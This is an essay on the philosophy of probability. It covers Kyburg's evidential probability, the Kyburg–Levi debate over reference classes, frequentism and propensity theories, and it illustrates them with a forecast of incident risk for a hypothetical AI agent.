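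Accepting statements at 95% also raises a problem that Kyburg himself pointed out, known as the lottery paradox. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% probability of losing. If we accept every statement that probable, we accept that each ticket will lose, even though we know that one will win. Kyburg answered that we may accept two statements separately without accepting their conjunction. A forecaster who accepts an interval for each of S's four classes is therefore not entitled to accept that all four intervals are correct.

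### When intervals conflict

When frequencies are exact, two classes disagree whenever their numbers differ. When frequencies are intervals, Kyburg counts two as conflicting if neither contains the other. If one lies inside the other, they agree, and the wider one reflects less information.

*Computing Reference Classes* (Loui, 2013), also a paper from the 1980s, illustrates this with baseball. Suppose the New York Mets' next game is at home, and we want the probability that they will win it. They win between 30% and 50% of their home games. A particular pitcher and a particular batter will both play, but we know nothing about how the team does at home with that pair, so the interval for that narrower class is [0, 1]. This interval contains [.3, .5], so the two don't conflict, and we can use the record for home games. If the interval were [.1, .6] for the narrower class and [.4, .8] for home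 games, the two would conflict, and we would use the narrower class.

In its later form, the system has three rules for removing classes:

- **Richness.** When two statistics conflict and one of them uses only part of a distribution that we know in full, drop that one.
- **Specificity.** When two of the remaining statistics conflict and one class lies inside the other, drop the broader class.
- **Precision.** Among the statistics still left, use the one with the narrowest interval.

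Richness is the least familiar of these. Imagine a warehouse with two bins of smoke detectors. The small bin holds 100, of which 50 are faulty, and the large bin holds 900, of which 90 are faulty. A worker tosses a fair coin to choose a bin and then takes a detector from it. Across the warehouse, 140 of 1,000 detectors are faulty, or 14%. But the worker is as likely to choose the small bin as the large one, so the frequency of faulty detectors among those chosen in this way is

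$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.50 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.10 = 0.30$$

The 14% leaves out how the worker chooses the bin, so we drop it and use 30%.

Specificity applies only when the intervals for two classes conflict, and this is Kyburg's main departure from Reichenbach. Reichenbach let forecasters judge which statistics are reliable. In Kyburg's system, that judgment follows from the width of the intervals. A class with few records has a wide interval, which will usually contain the interval for a larger class. The two intervals then don't conflict, and the forecaster uses the larger class because its interval is more precise.

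Thorn objects to how Kyburg's rules treat precision. When a rough interval for a narrower class contains the exact frequency for a broader one, the two do not conflict under Kyburg's test, so Kyburg uses the exact frequency. Thorn would instead estimate an exact frequency for the narrower class, as he did for the subclass of 100, and reason from that. Kyburg would question the basis for this estimate, because Thorn's averaging treats all the subclasses that fit what we know as equally probable, and Kyburg aimed to do without such probabilities.

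### System S

The table gives 95% intervals for S's four classes, calculated with the Clopper–Pearson method. They are slightly wider than the Wilson intervals given earlier because this method guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the underlying rate is. Kyburg's argument about the coin depends on that guarantee, and Wilson intervals have only approximately 95% coverage.

| Class | Incidents | 95% interval | Result under the rules |
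|---|---|---|---|
| All earlier agents | 6 of 40 | [.06, .30] | Dropped: conflicts with the 12 |
| Agents with open network access | 4 of 12 | [.10, .65] | Used |
| Agents from S's developer | 2 of 5 | [.05, .85] | Kept, but less precise |
| Agents with both features | 1 of 2 | [.01, .99] | Kept, but less precise |

Only the intervals for the 40 and the 12 conflict. They overlap, but the first starts lower and the second ends higher. The 12 are among the 40, so specificity removes the broader class. The intervals for the developer's five agents and for the two with both features contain the interval for the 12, [.10, .65], so they don't conflict with it. Given these four classes, S's evidential probability of an incident is therefore [.10, .65].

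AIC also selected the division by network access, but it gave a single rate of 33%, and readers can't tell from that number how little data it comes from. Kyburg's interval reflects the lack of data in its width, which runs from one in ten to nearly two in three.

A small change in the data can still change this answer greatly. Suppose that one of the four incidents among networked agents had instead involved another developer's agent without network access. The networked agents would then have 3 incidents in 12, with an interval from 5.5% to 57%. The interval for all 40 agents would still be 5.7% to 30%, which lies just inside the new one. The two intervals would therefore not conflict, and the precision rule would select the class of 40. S's highest possible probability would fall from 65% to 30%. Removing one incident from the networked agents should lower the estimate for S a little,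 but it is hard to see why it should halve the upper limit. The drop is this large because the rules treat two intervals as either conflicting or not, with no degrees in between.

When two classes conflict and neither contains the other, Kyburg's rules make both unusable, and the forecaster has to look for a third. In Loui's example, a team wins 40% to 80% of its home games and 30% to 70% of the games in which a certain batter plays. The rules don't allow the forecaster to use either the range the two intervals share or the whole range they cover.

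Loui describes one that she can construct. For S, she would pair each agent with open network access with each agent from S's developer, and keep only the pairs in which both agents had an incident or neither did. There are 4 × 2 = 8 pairs with two incidents and 8 × 3 = 24 with none, so the frequency of incidents is 8 in 32, or 25%. In general, for frequencies *a* and *b*, it is

$$\frac{ab}{ab + (1-a)(1-b)}$$

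Loui says this amounts to a kind of independence assumption, and that direct knowledge about agents with both features can rule it out. For S, the formula gives the odd result of 25%, which is lower than either 33% or 40%, even though both features go with more incidents than the 15% for all agents. The formula leaves out the 15%, so any frequency below one half counts as evidence against an incident. The independence calculation that starts from the 15% gave 65%.

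Constructed classes like this one are also candidate reference classes, so they can conflict with a choice that looked settled. With Kyburg's help, Loui wrote the first program to apply Kyburg's rules, and found that it handled the traditional puzzles as promised. But he also found that "bits of knowledge in all sorts of corners can be relevant", which made it hard to do any of the work in advance. He recommended the system for problems such as diagnosis, where avoiding error matters more than speed. Kyburg acknowledged a related problem in *The Reference Class* (1983). Under his 1974 version, it was hard to be sure that one had found the right class in a given example, so he offered a simpler definition of a random member.

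### What a single-case chance amounts to

Kyburg's statistical statements are about kinds of objects. The number in such a statement can be either the proportion of objects in a class that have some property or the chance that such an object has it. When we apply the statement to a particular object, the resulting probability describes how our knowledge bears on that object. Someone who says that S has a 10% chance of an incident might instead mean that S has a physical tendency of that strength, but Kyburg sees no use for such a claim about S alone. Reichenbach made a similar distinction between a frequency and the "weight" of a statement about an individual case, which we find by choosing a suitable reference class.

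In *Don't take unnecessary chances!*, Kyburg (2002) rejects the dominant argument for propensities, which is that we need them because frequencies can't supply probabilities for single cases. He argues that we can almost always account for single-case probabilities without propensities. In his view, we need them only in theoretical contexts, and even there our applications of probability need to depend on them only indirectly. Kyburg had dealt with the subject earlier in *Chance* (1976), where he cites Popper, Giere and the philosopher Hugh Mellor, among others.

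For example, physicists may be able to calculate a radioactive isotope's decay rate from theory before anyone has made enough of it to measure the rate. The chance given by the theory doesn't summarize any record, but it applies to every atom of the isotope, so a forecast for one atom can still be based on the class. The forecaster doesn't need to know about any tendency peculiar to that atom.

A chance statement about S is therefore warranted when we know a frequency or chance for some class, we know that S belongs to that class, and nothing in *K* makes S a non-random member of it. A physical theory could supply the number for the class, but nobody has a theory of AI agents that yields incident rates, so for S it has to come from records.

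Lewis's weighted coin shows how much Kyburg's rules differ from the Principal Principle. Lewis takes the person's certainty of a 50% chance as given and works out what follows from it, but Kyburg's rules would not let her accept that chance, because no frequency in her *K* supports it. The 86 heads in 100 tosses give an interval of about [.76, .96]. If the duplicates landed heads in 90% of 5,000 tosses, their interval would be about [.88, .92]. This lies inside the first interval, so the two agree and she should use the more precise one.

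Kyburg also rejects the objection that some events are too unusual for statistics. The psychologist Louis Narens had written that the uncertainties of business and war, unlike those of coin tosses, don't come from experiments anyone could repeat. Kyburg replies that every event is unique but also belongs to kinds. No one can repeat a particular toss at its own time and place, but we can repeat a toss that is similar in the respects that matter, and we learn from experience which respects those are. In his example, someone wonders whether his friend Sam will be at home this evening. The answer may depend on whether there is a good Western in town or a chemistry exam tomorrow. But if he has known Sam for years, he also has a rough idea of how often Sam goes out on weeknights. Kyburg warns against letting the variety of such knowledge become "an excuse for guessing wildly".

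### An estimate without a frequency

The analyst who gave 2% for S has read the code, watched the tests and talked to the engineers. Suppose she can't name any class of similar agents whose incident rate she knows. Her evidence still puts S in narrower classes, such as agents with this architecture that passed these tests, but the interval for each of these classes is [0, 1]. Since [0, 1] contains [.10, .65], the two don't conflict, and the precision rule removes [0, 1]. Her 2% never enters the comparison, because under Kyburg's rules an estimate that isn't based on a known frequency can't override a base rate.

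This is a strict form of replacement. For Kyburg, an unsupported 20%, which falls inside the interval, is no more warranted than an unsupported 2%. The records support the interval but don't favour any number inside it.

The analyst could give her estimate some support by tracking how often her verdicts are wrong. Suppose she has passed 50 earlier programs as safe, none of them AI agents, and one later broke into an outside system. If she also passes S, "S will cause an incident" is equivalent to "her verdict on S is wrong". Her past verdicts were wrong in 1 of 50 cases, or 2%, with a 95% interval of roughly [.00, .11].

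Even so, the analyst hasn't lowered S's probability. Her interval conflicts with [.10, .65], and neither the class of programs she has passed nor the class of networked agents lies inside the other. On the rules as Loui describes them, both intervals become unusable. Hers also conflicts with the intervals for the developer's five agents and for the two with both features. Unless the forecaster can find or construct another class that settles the matter, she is left with [0, 1]. She had a wide interval before she considered the careful analyst's good record, and now she has no information. It would be reasonable to trust the base rate less at this point, but few people would conclude that they knew nothing.

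A more basic objection is that people can understand how something works without having counted cases. If an engineer finds that the filter between S and the internet is switched off, an incident surely becomes more probable, whether or not anyone has recorded what happens to agents with disabled filters. Kyburg could reply that the engineer does know something about frequencies, since she has seen what happens when other safeguards are off. That knowledge may be rough, but so is our knowledge of Sam's evenings, and intervals were meant for such cases. The reply is plausible for a disabled filter but weaker for a feature no earlier system had, where even a rough frequency is hard to find. Under Kyburg's rules, we then keep using the old class. Levi disagreed with him on this point, and it is where evidential probability can depart from conditionalization.

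### Whether an interval is enough

In *Philosophies of Probability*, Jon Williamson (2005) describes objective Bayesianism, which also ties credences to known frequencies but doesn't leave them as intervals. He objects that Kyburg stops at an interval, when someone who has to act needs a single degree of belief. An objective Bayesian therefore adopts the most noncommittal credence that the evidence allows, which with two possible outcomes is the value closest to one half. For S, whose interval is [.10, .65], that is 50%. If the forecaster had only the interval for all 40 agents, [.06, .30], it would be 30%.

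A defender of Kyburg can reply that this last step adds a number without adding evidence. The 50% comes from dividing the future into "incident" and "no incident", and it matches the observed frequency among the two agents with both features only by coincidence. If the forecaster instead distinguishes between no incident, a minor one and a serious one, the most noncommittal credences are one third each. The probability of some incident would then be 67%, slightly above the range, so she would have to settle for 65%. Her probability has risen from 50% to 65% because she described the outcomes in more detail, much as the probability for van Fraassen's cubes depended on whether we measured length or volume. An objective Bayesian can answer that the choice of description is itself part of what a person knows, but the forecaster has learned nothing about S by changing the description.

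Some decisions don't need the extra step. Suppose an incident would cost the customer $1 million and S would save her $50,000 in its first year. If she cares only about expected money, she should refuse S when the probability of an incident is above 5%, and all of [.10, .65] is. If S would save her $800,000 instead, she should accept it, because the expected loss is at most $650,000.

If S would save the customer $300,000, the interval doesn't settle whether she should accept, because the expected loss could be anywhere from $100,000 to $650,000. Kyburg wrote that his concept of probability was meant to be the only measure of uncertainty anyone needs for making decisions, but here she needs a further rule. She could assume the worst, use the objective Bayesian's 50%, or use the 33% observed among the 12 agents. She would refuse under all three, though only narrowly under the third. If S would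 save her $400,000, she would accept under the third and still refuse under the other two. Kyburg's interval gives no reason to prefer any of the three, and he would say that the 12 records don't either.

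## Kyburg and Levi on differences whose effect is unknown

Suppose S's developer trained it with a new method that none of the 40 earlier agents had, and nobody knows whether the method affects the frequency of incidents. Kyburg thought the forecaster could still use the record of the 12 agents with open network access, which gave [.10, .65], until someone showed that the method does affect it. Isaac Levi, a philosopher at Columbia University, thought she first needed grounds to believe that the method makes no difference. They argued about this from the 1970s into the 2000s, often using the example of an imaginary Swede called Petersen.

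### Petersen the Swede

In the example, 90% of Swedes are Protestants, and Petersen is a Swede. If that is all we know, Kyburg gives a probability of .9 that Petersen is a Protestant. Suppose we then learn that he lives in Malmö, but have no figures on religion there. We know only that the share of Protestants among Malmö's Swedes is between 0 and 1. Under Kyburg's rules, a narrower class displaces a broader one only if their intervals conflict, and these don't, because [0, 1] contains .9. The probability stays at .9, and we can ignore where Petersen lives until we learn more about the share of Protestants in Malmö.

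Levi (1983), in *Kyburg on Random Designators*, argues that we should use the chance relative to the most specific description we know to be true of the trial. In his example, he tosses a coin at a particular time in 728 Philosophy Hall, so the relevant chance is that of heads on a toss of that coin by Levi at that time in that room. People usually use the chance of heads on any toss of the coin. Levi accepts this when the time, the room and the tosser make no difference to the chance, but he insists that treating them as irrelevant is a substantive assumption about chances and not a rule of method.

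Levi reasons from chances, so he also needs a link between the proportion of Protestants and Petersen. A lottery among all Swedes that picked Petersen would provide one, because it had a .9 chance of picking a Protestant. But if we know that it picked someone from Malmö, we can describe the draw more specifically, and the chance that a draw of a Malmö resident yields a Protestant is the proportion of Protestants in Malmö, which we don't know. We can use .9 only if we have reason to think that living in Malmö is irrelevant to the chance of drawing a Protestant.

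For S, the new training method corresponds to Malmö. There are no records of networked agents trained this way, so Kyburg's interval for them is [0, 1], and the forecaster keeps [.10, .65]. Levi would ask her why she thinks the method is irrelevant. If she has no answer, the 12 records don't limit S's chance.

It can take several bad outcomes to show that the method is relevant in Kyburg's sense. Suppose developers release more networked agents trained with it, and every one has an incident in its first year. We can leave aside the classes based on S's developer. After two agents, the 95% interval for the new method is [.16, 1]. This contains the updated interval for all networked agents, [.18, .71], so the forecaster still ignores the method. After three, the intervals are [.29, 1] and [.21, .73]. Neither contains the other, so they conflict, and she switches to [.29, 1].

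### Probabilities that do not fit together

Levi's main objection is that Kyburg's probabilities can't all come from one coherent set of credences. Seidenfeld gives Levi's counterexample in a footnote to *Direct Inference and Inverse Inference* (1978). We can put it in terms of Petersen by supposing that the share of Protestants in Malmö is 85%, 91% or 95%, and that we don't know which. Kyburg's rules then give these probabilities that Petersen is a Protestant:

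| What we know about Malmö's share | Class used | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| It is 85%, 91% or 95% | Swedes | .90 |
| It is 85% or 91% | Swedes | .90 |
| It is 85% or 95% | Swedes | .90 |
| It is 85% | Swedes in Malmö | .85 |
| It is 91% | Swedes in Malmö | .91 |
| It is 95% | Swedes in Malmö | .95 |

In the first three rows, the range for Malmö contains .90, so there is no conflict and we use the figure for all Swedes. In the last three, the exact figure for Malmö conflicts with .90, so we use the narrower class.

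Each row looks reasonable on its own. But suppose one credence function *P* produced them all by conditionalization. Let *H* be the statement that Petersen is a Protestant, and let *s* be the probability that Malmö's share is 95%. By the law of total probability, the credence in *H* is an average of the credences it would have if the share were 95% and if it were not:

$$P(H) = s \times 0.95 + (1-s) \times 0.90 = 0.90$$

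The equation holds only if *s* is 0. We can also split the possibilities into a share of 91% and a share of 85% or 95%. Then .90 has to be a weighted average of .91 and .90, so the probability of a 91% share is also 0. The share must therefore be 85%, but then the credence in *H* should be .85, not .90. So no credence function can match the whole table.

A bet shows why this might matter. Suppose a ticket pays 100 kronor if Petersen is a Protestant. We value it at 90 kronor today, and tomorrow's newspaper will report whether Malmö's share is 95%. If it is, we will value the ticket at 95 kronor; otherwise, we will still value it at 90. Our valuation can rise but not fall, so 90 is too low today unless we are certain that the share isn't 95%. Someone could buy the ticket from us today and sell it back tomorrow at prices we consider fair, and we might lose 5 kronor but could not gain anything.

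Kyburg violates a principle that Levi calls confirmational conditionalization. It applies to a person's standard for deciding which credences a body of knowledge supports. If she adds *E* to that knowledge, the standard should give her the credences she already had conditional on *E*. Ordinary conditionalization follows if she keeps the same standard when she learns *E*.

Kyburg replied in *Conditionalization* (1980) that he had never endorsed the principle. Bayesians often interpret a conditional probability as the fair price of a called-off bet. For example, we might bet today that Petersen is a Protestant, with all stakes returned if Malmö's share turns out not to be 91%. Kyburg pointed out that this is different from a bet we make after learning that the share is 91%, because by then we know more, and a different reference class may be the right one. Today's bets have to be consistent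 with one another, but Kyburg denied that they determine tomorrow's prices. He still rejected the principle in *Against Conditionalization* (1989), which he wrote with Bacchus and Thalos.

Levi responds to this defence in *Indeterminate Probability and Change of View* (2002). If Malmö's share isn't 91%, the called-off bet pays the same whichever side we took, so that possibility gives us no reason to prefer one side to the other. Learning that the share is 91% only removes that possibility, so Levi asks why it should change our preference.

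I find this persuasive when the same standard applies before and after, but that is what Kyburg disputes.

On his view, new knowledge can remove possibilities and also change which frequencies apply to the case.

### When the order of the flips matters

Seidenfeld also objected that Kyburg's way of inferring a frequency from a sample violates the sufficiency principle. A statistic is sufficient for an unknown quantity if, once we know the statistic, the probabilities of the remaining details of the data don't depend on that quantity. Under this principle, two sets of data with the same sufficient statistic support the same conclusions about the quantity. For independent flips of one coin, the number of heads is sufficient for θ, the long-run share of heads, so the order of the flips shouldn't matter.

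A variation on the bent coin example shows how the order of the flips could matter under Kyburg's rules. The coin landed heads on 67 of 100 flips. In at least 95% of runs of 100 flips, the share of heads is within 10 percentage points of θ, so the forecaster accepted that θ is between 57% and 77%. But suppose that 22 of the first 25 flips, or 88%, were heads. Then θ is between 57% and 77% if and only if the share of heads in those 25 flips was 11 to 31 points above θ. Whatever θ is, the share of heads is that far above it in fewer than one in five runs of 25 flips.

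The statement about θ now has a probability of at least 95% based on runs of 100 flips, but less than 20% based on runs of 25. These probabilities conflict and neither reference class lies inside the other, so the forecaster can't use either. If 17 of the first 25 flips had been heads, with the total still at 67, there would have been no conflict and the forecaster could still have accepted the range. A defender of Kyburg could add a rule that a whole sample takes priority over any part of it. That would fix this example, but the defender would be conceding that the original rules were incomplete.

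### A definite probability from complete ignorance

Levi's 2002 paper has two examples in which Kyburg's rules seem to give bad advice even if we don't care about conditionalization. In the first, someone tosses a fair coin to decide which of two urns to draw a ball from. If it lands heads, the ball comes from urn A, which has 90 red balls out of 100. If it lands tails, the ball comes from urn B, which has either 90 or 80 red balls out of 100, and nobody knows which. Across all such trials, the frequency of red is therefore between 85% and 90%.

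Jones then learns that the coin landed tails. The frequency of red in urn B is between 80% and 90%. This range contains the range for all trials, so under Kyburg's rules Jones keeps using [.85, .90]. But half the trials that interval describes are draws from urn A, and Jones knows that his ball didn't come from there. Learning that the coin landed tails can't be a reason to think red more likely, and it may be a reason to think it less likely, yet his probability doesn't change.

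Jones's probability for a white ball does change. Urn B has one white ball and urn A has none, so the frequency of white is 0.5% across all trials and 1% in urn B. These frequencies conflict, so Jones has to use the one for urn B. He therefore uses one reference class to predict whether the ball is red and another to predict whether the same ball is white.

In the second example, urn C has 90 black balls and 10 white ones, while urn D has 10 black and 90 white. Smith doesn't know how the urn was chosen, so Kyburg gives the probability that it is C as [0, 1], which represents complete ignorance. Call a draw a winner if it is a black ball from C or a white ball from D. Whichever urn it is, 90% of draws are winners. Smith then sees a black ball, so the urn is C if and only if the draw was a winner. After this single draw, Kyburg's rules give an exact probability of .9 that the urn is C.

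Bayes' theorem shows what is missing. If the probability of C was *p* before the draw, then after a black ball it should be

$$\frac{0.9p}{0.9p + 0.1(1-p)}$$

This equals 90% only if *p* was 50%. If *p* was 10%, the answer is 50%, and if *p* was 1%, it is about 8%. The last calculation is the same as for the disease that 10 of 1,000 patients have, where Kyburg's rules correctly gave 8%. If the forecaster knew nothing about how common the disease was, the same rules would give 90%.

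One argument for the 90% is that if Smith always guesses C after a black ball and D after a white one, he will be right about 90% of the time in the long run, however people choose the urns. But this rate is guaranteed only across all draws together. If the urn is nearly always D, most of his correct guesses will follow white balls, and he will usually be wrong after a black one.

Levi thinks Kyburg is promising "something for nothing". He recognises that the examples may not persuade Kyburg, who answered the lottery paradox by accepting statements without accepting their conjunction. Someone willing to do that is unlikely to be troubled by violating conditionalization too. Thorn starts from Kyburg's approach but agrees that past theories draw some wrong conclusions from uninformative frequencies, and he modifies Kyburg's rules to avoid them.

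### Kyburg's puzzle for Levi

Levi discussed chances and frequencies in *Direct Inference and Confirmational Conditionalization* (1981), a reply to van Fraassen. In *Levi, Petersen, and Direct Inference* (1983), Kyburg praised the paper's precision but thought it left a puzzle. If someone draws Petersen at random from among Swedes, 90% of whom are Protestants, we can conclude that the chance he is a Protestant is .9. Kyburg argued that applying this principle generally usually gives a very wide interval, such as [0, 1].

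The lottery picked a Swede, but it also picked someone from Malmö, perhaps with a certain street and surname. Each detail gives a narrower class that we know less about, until the class contains only Petersen. If we always have to use the narrowest class, the 90% seems to become useless as soon as we know whom the lottery picked.

Levi can say that we may ignore the street and the surname if we know that they are irrelevant, but his rule gives no method for judging whether they are. The surname may be relevant, since surnames often go with family origins, and family origins with religion. Kyburg asked how we can tell when direct inference is useful if we can't always combine chances with frequencies, or if other considerations can override the result. Under his own rules, we use the frequency until another one conflicts with it.

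Mark Stone, a philosopher at the University of Rochester, where Kyburg taught, reviewed the dispute in *Kyburg, Levi, and Petersen* (1987) and concluded that both men had missed its significance. He thought it wasn't enough for Levi to show that Kyburg violates confirmational conditionalization, and that Kyburg had failed to show anything wrong with Levi's way of choosing a reference class. In Stone's view, the Petersen case instead reveals a defect in Levi's account of credences that don't come from direct inference, and another in how Kyburg associates indexes with a body of knowledge.

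Levi's defect matters for S because direct inference stops when the forecaster reaches the new training method, and any further progress depends on credences of the other kind. Kyburg's results can depend heavily on his index, which is roughly the probability a statement needs for acceptance, such as 95%. In the altered records, only 3 of the 12 networked agents had incidents. At the 95% level, the interval for all 40 agents just fits inside the interval for the 12, so the forecaster uses [.06, .30]. At the 90% level, the intervals become [.07, .27] and [.07, .53]. Before rounding, the first starts slightly lower, so they conflict and she has to use the second. The upper limit for S rises from 30% to 53% because she accepted statements on slightly weaker evidence.

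### What each view costs a forecaster

Kyburg's rules can lead a forecaster to ignore a difference that matters. This risk is greatest when she knows which direction any effect would go. Suppose she knew that exactly one third of networked agents have incidents, and that the new training method either has no effect or doubles the rate. The rate for agents like S is then between one third and two thirds. Because this range includes one third, under Kyburg's rules she keeps using that figure, even though the method can only make S more dangerous. If she learned that the method does double the rate, the two rates would conflict, and her probability would jump to two thirds.

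If the forecaster has no idea whether the new method raises or lowers the rate, ignoring it is easier to defend, because her estimate may be too high or too low but she has no reason to adjust it in one direction. Even then, the width of [.10, .65] reflects only the small number of networked agents in the records. It doesn't allow for the possibility that the new method makes those records a poor guide to S, so a forecaster who reports this interval may seem more certain than she is.

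Levi's rule has the opposite problem, because almost every new case has some feature whose effect nobody has measured. Insurers are surely right to ignore the colour of a front door, but AI agents differ in their training data, architecture and the tools they can use, and there is little evidence about which of these differences matter. If the forecaster can't call the new method irrelevant and has no other basis for a credence, she is left with [0, 1]. The interval [.10, .65] settled the customer's decision both when S would save her $50,000 and when it would save her $800,000, but [0, 1] doesn't settle it in either case.

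Levi thinks she can go further, because he allows people to adopt more definite credences than logic requires, as long as they are prepared to revise them. If two colleagues disagree about the training method, he would have them move to a position that rules out neither view while they investigate. In the example with the doubled rate, this means considering every probability from one third to two thirds. If they later agree that the two possibilities are equally likely, they can settle on 50%.

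This uses the base rate without letting it override everything else, but the 50% depends on a judgment that no record supports. Levi says people should choose such starting probabilities in the context of the problem. He admits that appeals to context can be "the refuge of the philosophical scoundrel" unless one specifies how context should guide the choice, and he leaves that for another occasion. Kyburg could fairly say that a forecaster who wants a low number for S will find a context that supports one.

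If many of the earlier agents also had a feature that nobody had tried before, having an untested feature doesn't set S apart from them. Some of those features may have caused incidents and others may have prevented them, so the base rate already includes the effects of some past surprises. This gives her a reason to keep using the base rate for S even though its training method is new. The reason is weaker if the method is a much bigger change than the earlier features were, and she can't learn that from a count of past incidents.

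## How an objective chance can differ from an observed frequency

Even if S had no untested feature, its chance of an incident could differ from every rate in the forecaster's table. Forty agents are a small sample, and their own chances may have varied widely. Many philosophers also think that a chance is not a frequency, so that even a perfect count of a huge class would only be evidence about the chance.

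### Small samples and clean records

Suppose each trial in a series has the same chance *h* of producing some outcome, and no trial affects any other. Lewis shows that the chance of getting the outcome exactly *k* times in *n* trials is then

$$\frac{n!}{k!\,(n-k)!}\; h^{k}(1-h)^{n-k}$$

A fair coin tossed 1,000 times has about a 2.5% chance of landing heads exactly 500 times. The observed frequency of heads therefore almost always differs from the 50% chance of heads on each toss, though usually not by much, since roughly 95% of such series contain between 469 and 531 heads. In longer series, the frequency tends to be closer to the chance. But unless the chance is 0 or 1, every possible frequency has some chance of occurring, so even a very long series could be badly unrepresentative.

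The same formula shows that the 40 earlier agents provide little evidence about the underlying chance of an incident. If each agent had a 15% chance, exactly six incidents would occur about 17% of the time, compared with about 11% of the time if each had a 10% chance. The records therefore support 15% over 10% by a factor of only 1.6.

When the outcome never occurs, the formula reduces to (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, where *p* is the chance per trial. S got through all 600 of its test episodes without an incident. To find out how high its chance per test could be before such a clean record became surprising, statisticians often set this expression equal to 5%:

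$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. For 600 tests, the bound is 0.5% per test. If S had that chance of an incident in each test, it would have a clean record about one time in twenty. The tests are a reason to doubt chances above 0.5%, but they hardly help distinguish between lower ones. S would have a clean record 55% of the time if its chance were 1 in 1,000, and 94% of the time if it were 1 in 10,000.

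The test results alone don't justify concluding that S's chance is below 0.5% with 95% probability. The forecaster would also need credences about the chance from before the tests or, on Kyburg's method, a body of knowledge with no evidence that these 600 tests are atypical. The 0.5% bound also assumes that the tests are independent. If the 600 consist of 60 tasks run ten times each, and S always does the same thing on the same task, the developer effectively has only 60 tests, and the bound rises to 5%. The bound is also for a single test, not for a year of customers' tasks.

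### Averages that hide different chances

A larger sample reduces these errors, but it may not reveal that the cases in a class have different chances. Suppose half of all agents have a 2% chance of an incident in a year and the other half have a 28% chance, so the average is 15%. If we draw agents at random from this mixture and watch each one for a single year, every possible number of incidents is as probable as if all the agents had a 15% chance. So we couldn't distinguish the two situations even with a million one-year records, unless we also knew something that separated the safe agents from the dangerous ones.

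A second year of records could. If all agents have a 15% chance, those that had an incident in the first year will have one in the second year 15% of the time, like the rest. In the mixture, agents with a first-year incident will have another 26% of the time, and the others will have one 13% of the time. (This assumes that nobody repairs or withdraws an agent after an incident, which developers presumably would.)

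The philosopher Jenann Ismael thinks much of the confusion about probability comes from mixing up general and single-case probabilities. In *A Modest Proposal About Chance* (2011), a general probability applies to a class, such as rolls of unbiased dice, and stays the same over time, while a single-case probability applies to one particular roll and can change from one moment to the next. The 15% is at best a general probability, and in the mixture it is correct for the class but wrong for every agent in it.

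### Hájek's case against frequentism

A frequentist could reply that the safe and the dangerous agents belong to different classes, and that within each class the chance is the frequency. *"Mises redux" — Redux* (Hájek 1996) gives fifteen arguments against identifying probabilities with actual frequencies in finite classes. The best-known example is a coin tossed only once, but more tosses don't remove the difficulty. A coin tossed 1,001 times can't land heads exactly half the time, so on the frequentist view it can't be fair, although it might have been if someone had tossed it once more.

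The problem of the single case also applies to a long series of trials. Hájek points out that we can regard 1,000 coin tosses as one trial of a bigger experiment. That experiment took place once and gave one particular sequence of heads and tails, so the frequency of that sequence is 1. Yet if the coin was fair, the chance of getting exactly that sequence was 1 in 2<sup>1000</sup>. Quantum mechanics also assigns some outcomes irrational probabilities, which a frequency in a finite series can't equal because it is a ratio of two whole numbers.

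The single-case argument matters far more to a forecaster than the argument about the coin with 1,001 tosses. The coin's closest possible frequency to one half is about 49.95%, and nobody would bet differently because of that difference. But a forecaster can't tell from S's own record of 0% or 100% how risky it was to release S.

Some frequentists say that finite frequencies are only approximations to probabilities. Steeger describes a rough consensus among philosophers of probability that frequentism still fails as an account of what probabilities are. If a frequency approximates a probability, frequentists still need to explain what that probability is.

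One answer is that an objective chance is a hypothetical frequency, not an observed one. Hájek, in *Fifteen arguments against hypothetical frequentism*, defines the probability of *A* among *B*s on this view as the value that the frequency would approach if there were an infinite sequence of *B*s. Lewis objects that no particular sequence is the one that would occur if we tossed a coin forever. Countless sequences might occur, with many different frequencies, and a fair coin might even land heads every time.

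The order of the results also affects the limit. If heads and tails alternate forever, the frequency of heads approaches one half. If we rearrange the same results so that two heads come before each tail, it approaches two thirds. Listing them in order of time is the natural choice, but a frequentist has to explain why the chance on a single toss should depend on the order of all the others.

Hoefer (2007), in *The Third Way on Objective Probability*, also rejects hypothetical frequencies unless someone can say what makes claims about them true. But he builds his own account of chance from actual frequencies, whose defects he thinks philosophers usually exaggerate.

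### Chance as a physical tendency

Popper gave up frequentism over an example with two dice. Someone makes a long series of throws with a die loaded to land on six a quarter of the time, but now and then substitutes a fair one. The frequency of sixes in the whole series stays close to one quarter. Even if the fair die is thrown only two or three times, we would say that the chance of a six on each of those throws is one sixth. A frequentist can answer that those throws belong to a different class, the throws of fair dice. Popper replied that we then have to define the class by the physical conditions that produce its members, so we may as well attribute the probability to those conditions.

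He called this probability a propensity, though unlike Giere he meant a tendency over many throws. Hugh Mellor compared propensities to dispositions like fragility. A glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and a coin can be biased even if nobody ever tosses it. If someone does toss it, the bias shows itself as a chance of heads on that toss.

Paul Humphreys objected in 1985 that propensities can't be probabilities, because they have a direction in time and probabilities do not. Suppose a photon leaves a lamp with a 50% propensity to reach a half-silvered mirror. If it reaches the mirror, it has a 50% propensity to pass through, and it can't pass through without reaching it. With *R* for reaching the mirror and *T* for passing through, Bayes' theorem gives

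$$P(R \mid T) = \frac{P(T \mid R)\,P(R)}{P(T)} = \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.25} = 1$$

Humphreys considers a photon that has a 50% chance of reaching a mirror, which it may then pass through. Anyone who learns that the photon passed through should be certain that it reached the mirror, and the probability calculus requires the same 100% conditional probability. But passing through happens later and can't influence whether the photon reached the mirror. So if the probability is a physical tendency, Humphreys argues, the photon's tendency to reach the mirror should be 50% whether or not it later passes through.

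A defender can say that conditional propensities are just ratios of unconditional ones, with no influence running from the condition to the event. Conditional propensities then obey the probability calculus, but they no longer measure how strongly one thing tends to bring about another. Humphreys, in *Some Considerations on Conditional Chances*, distinguishes at least three versions of the paradox and says that some replies address only one. He concludes that no reply so far has shown conditional single-case propensities to be standard probabilities.

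Defining propensities over the long run may not avoid the paradox. In *A Critique of Empiricist Propensity Theories*, Suárez (2014) finds Donald Gillies's long-run theory vulnerable to a variant of it. He thinks we can avoid this problem if we stop identifying propensities with objective probabilities. Propensities could still be the physical properties that give rise to chances, much as they were for Mellor.

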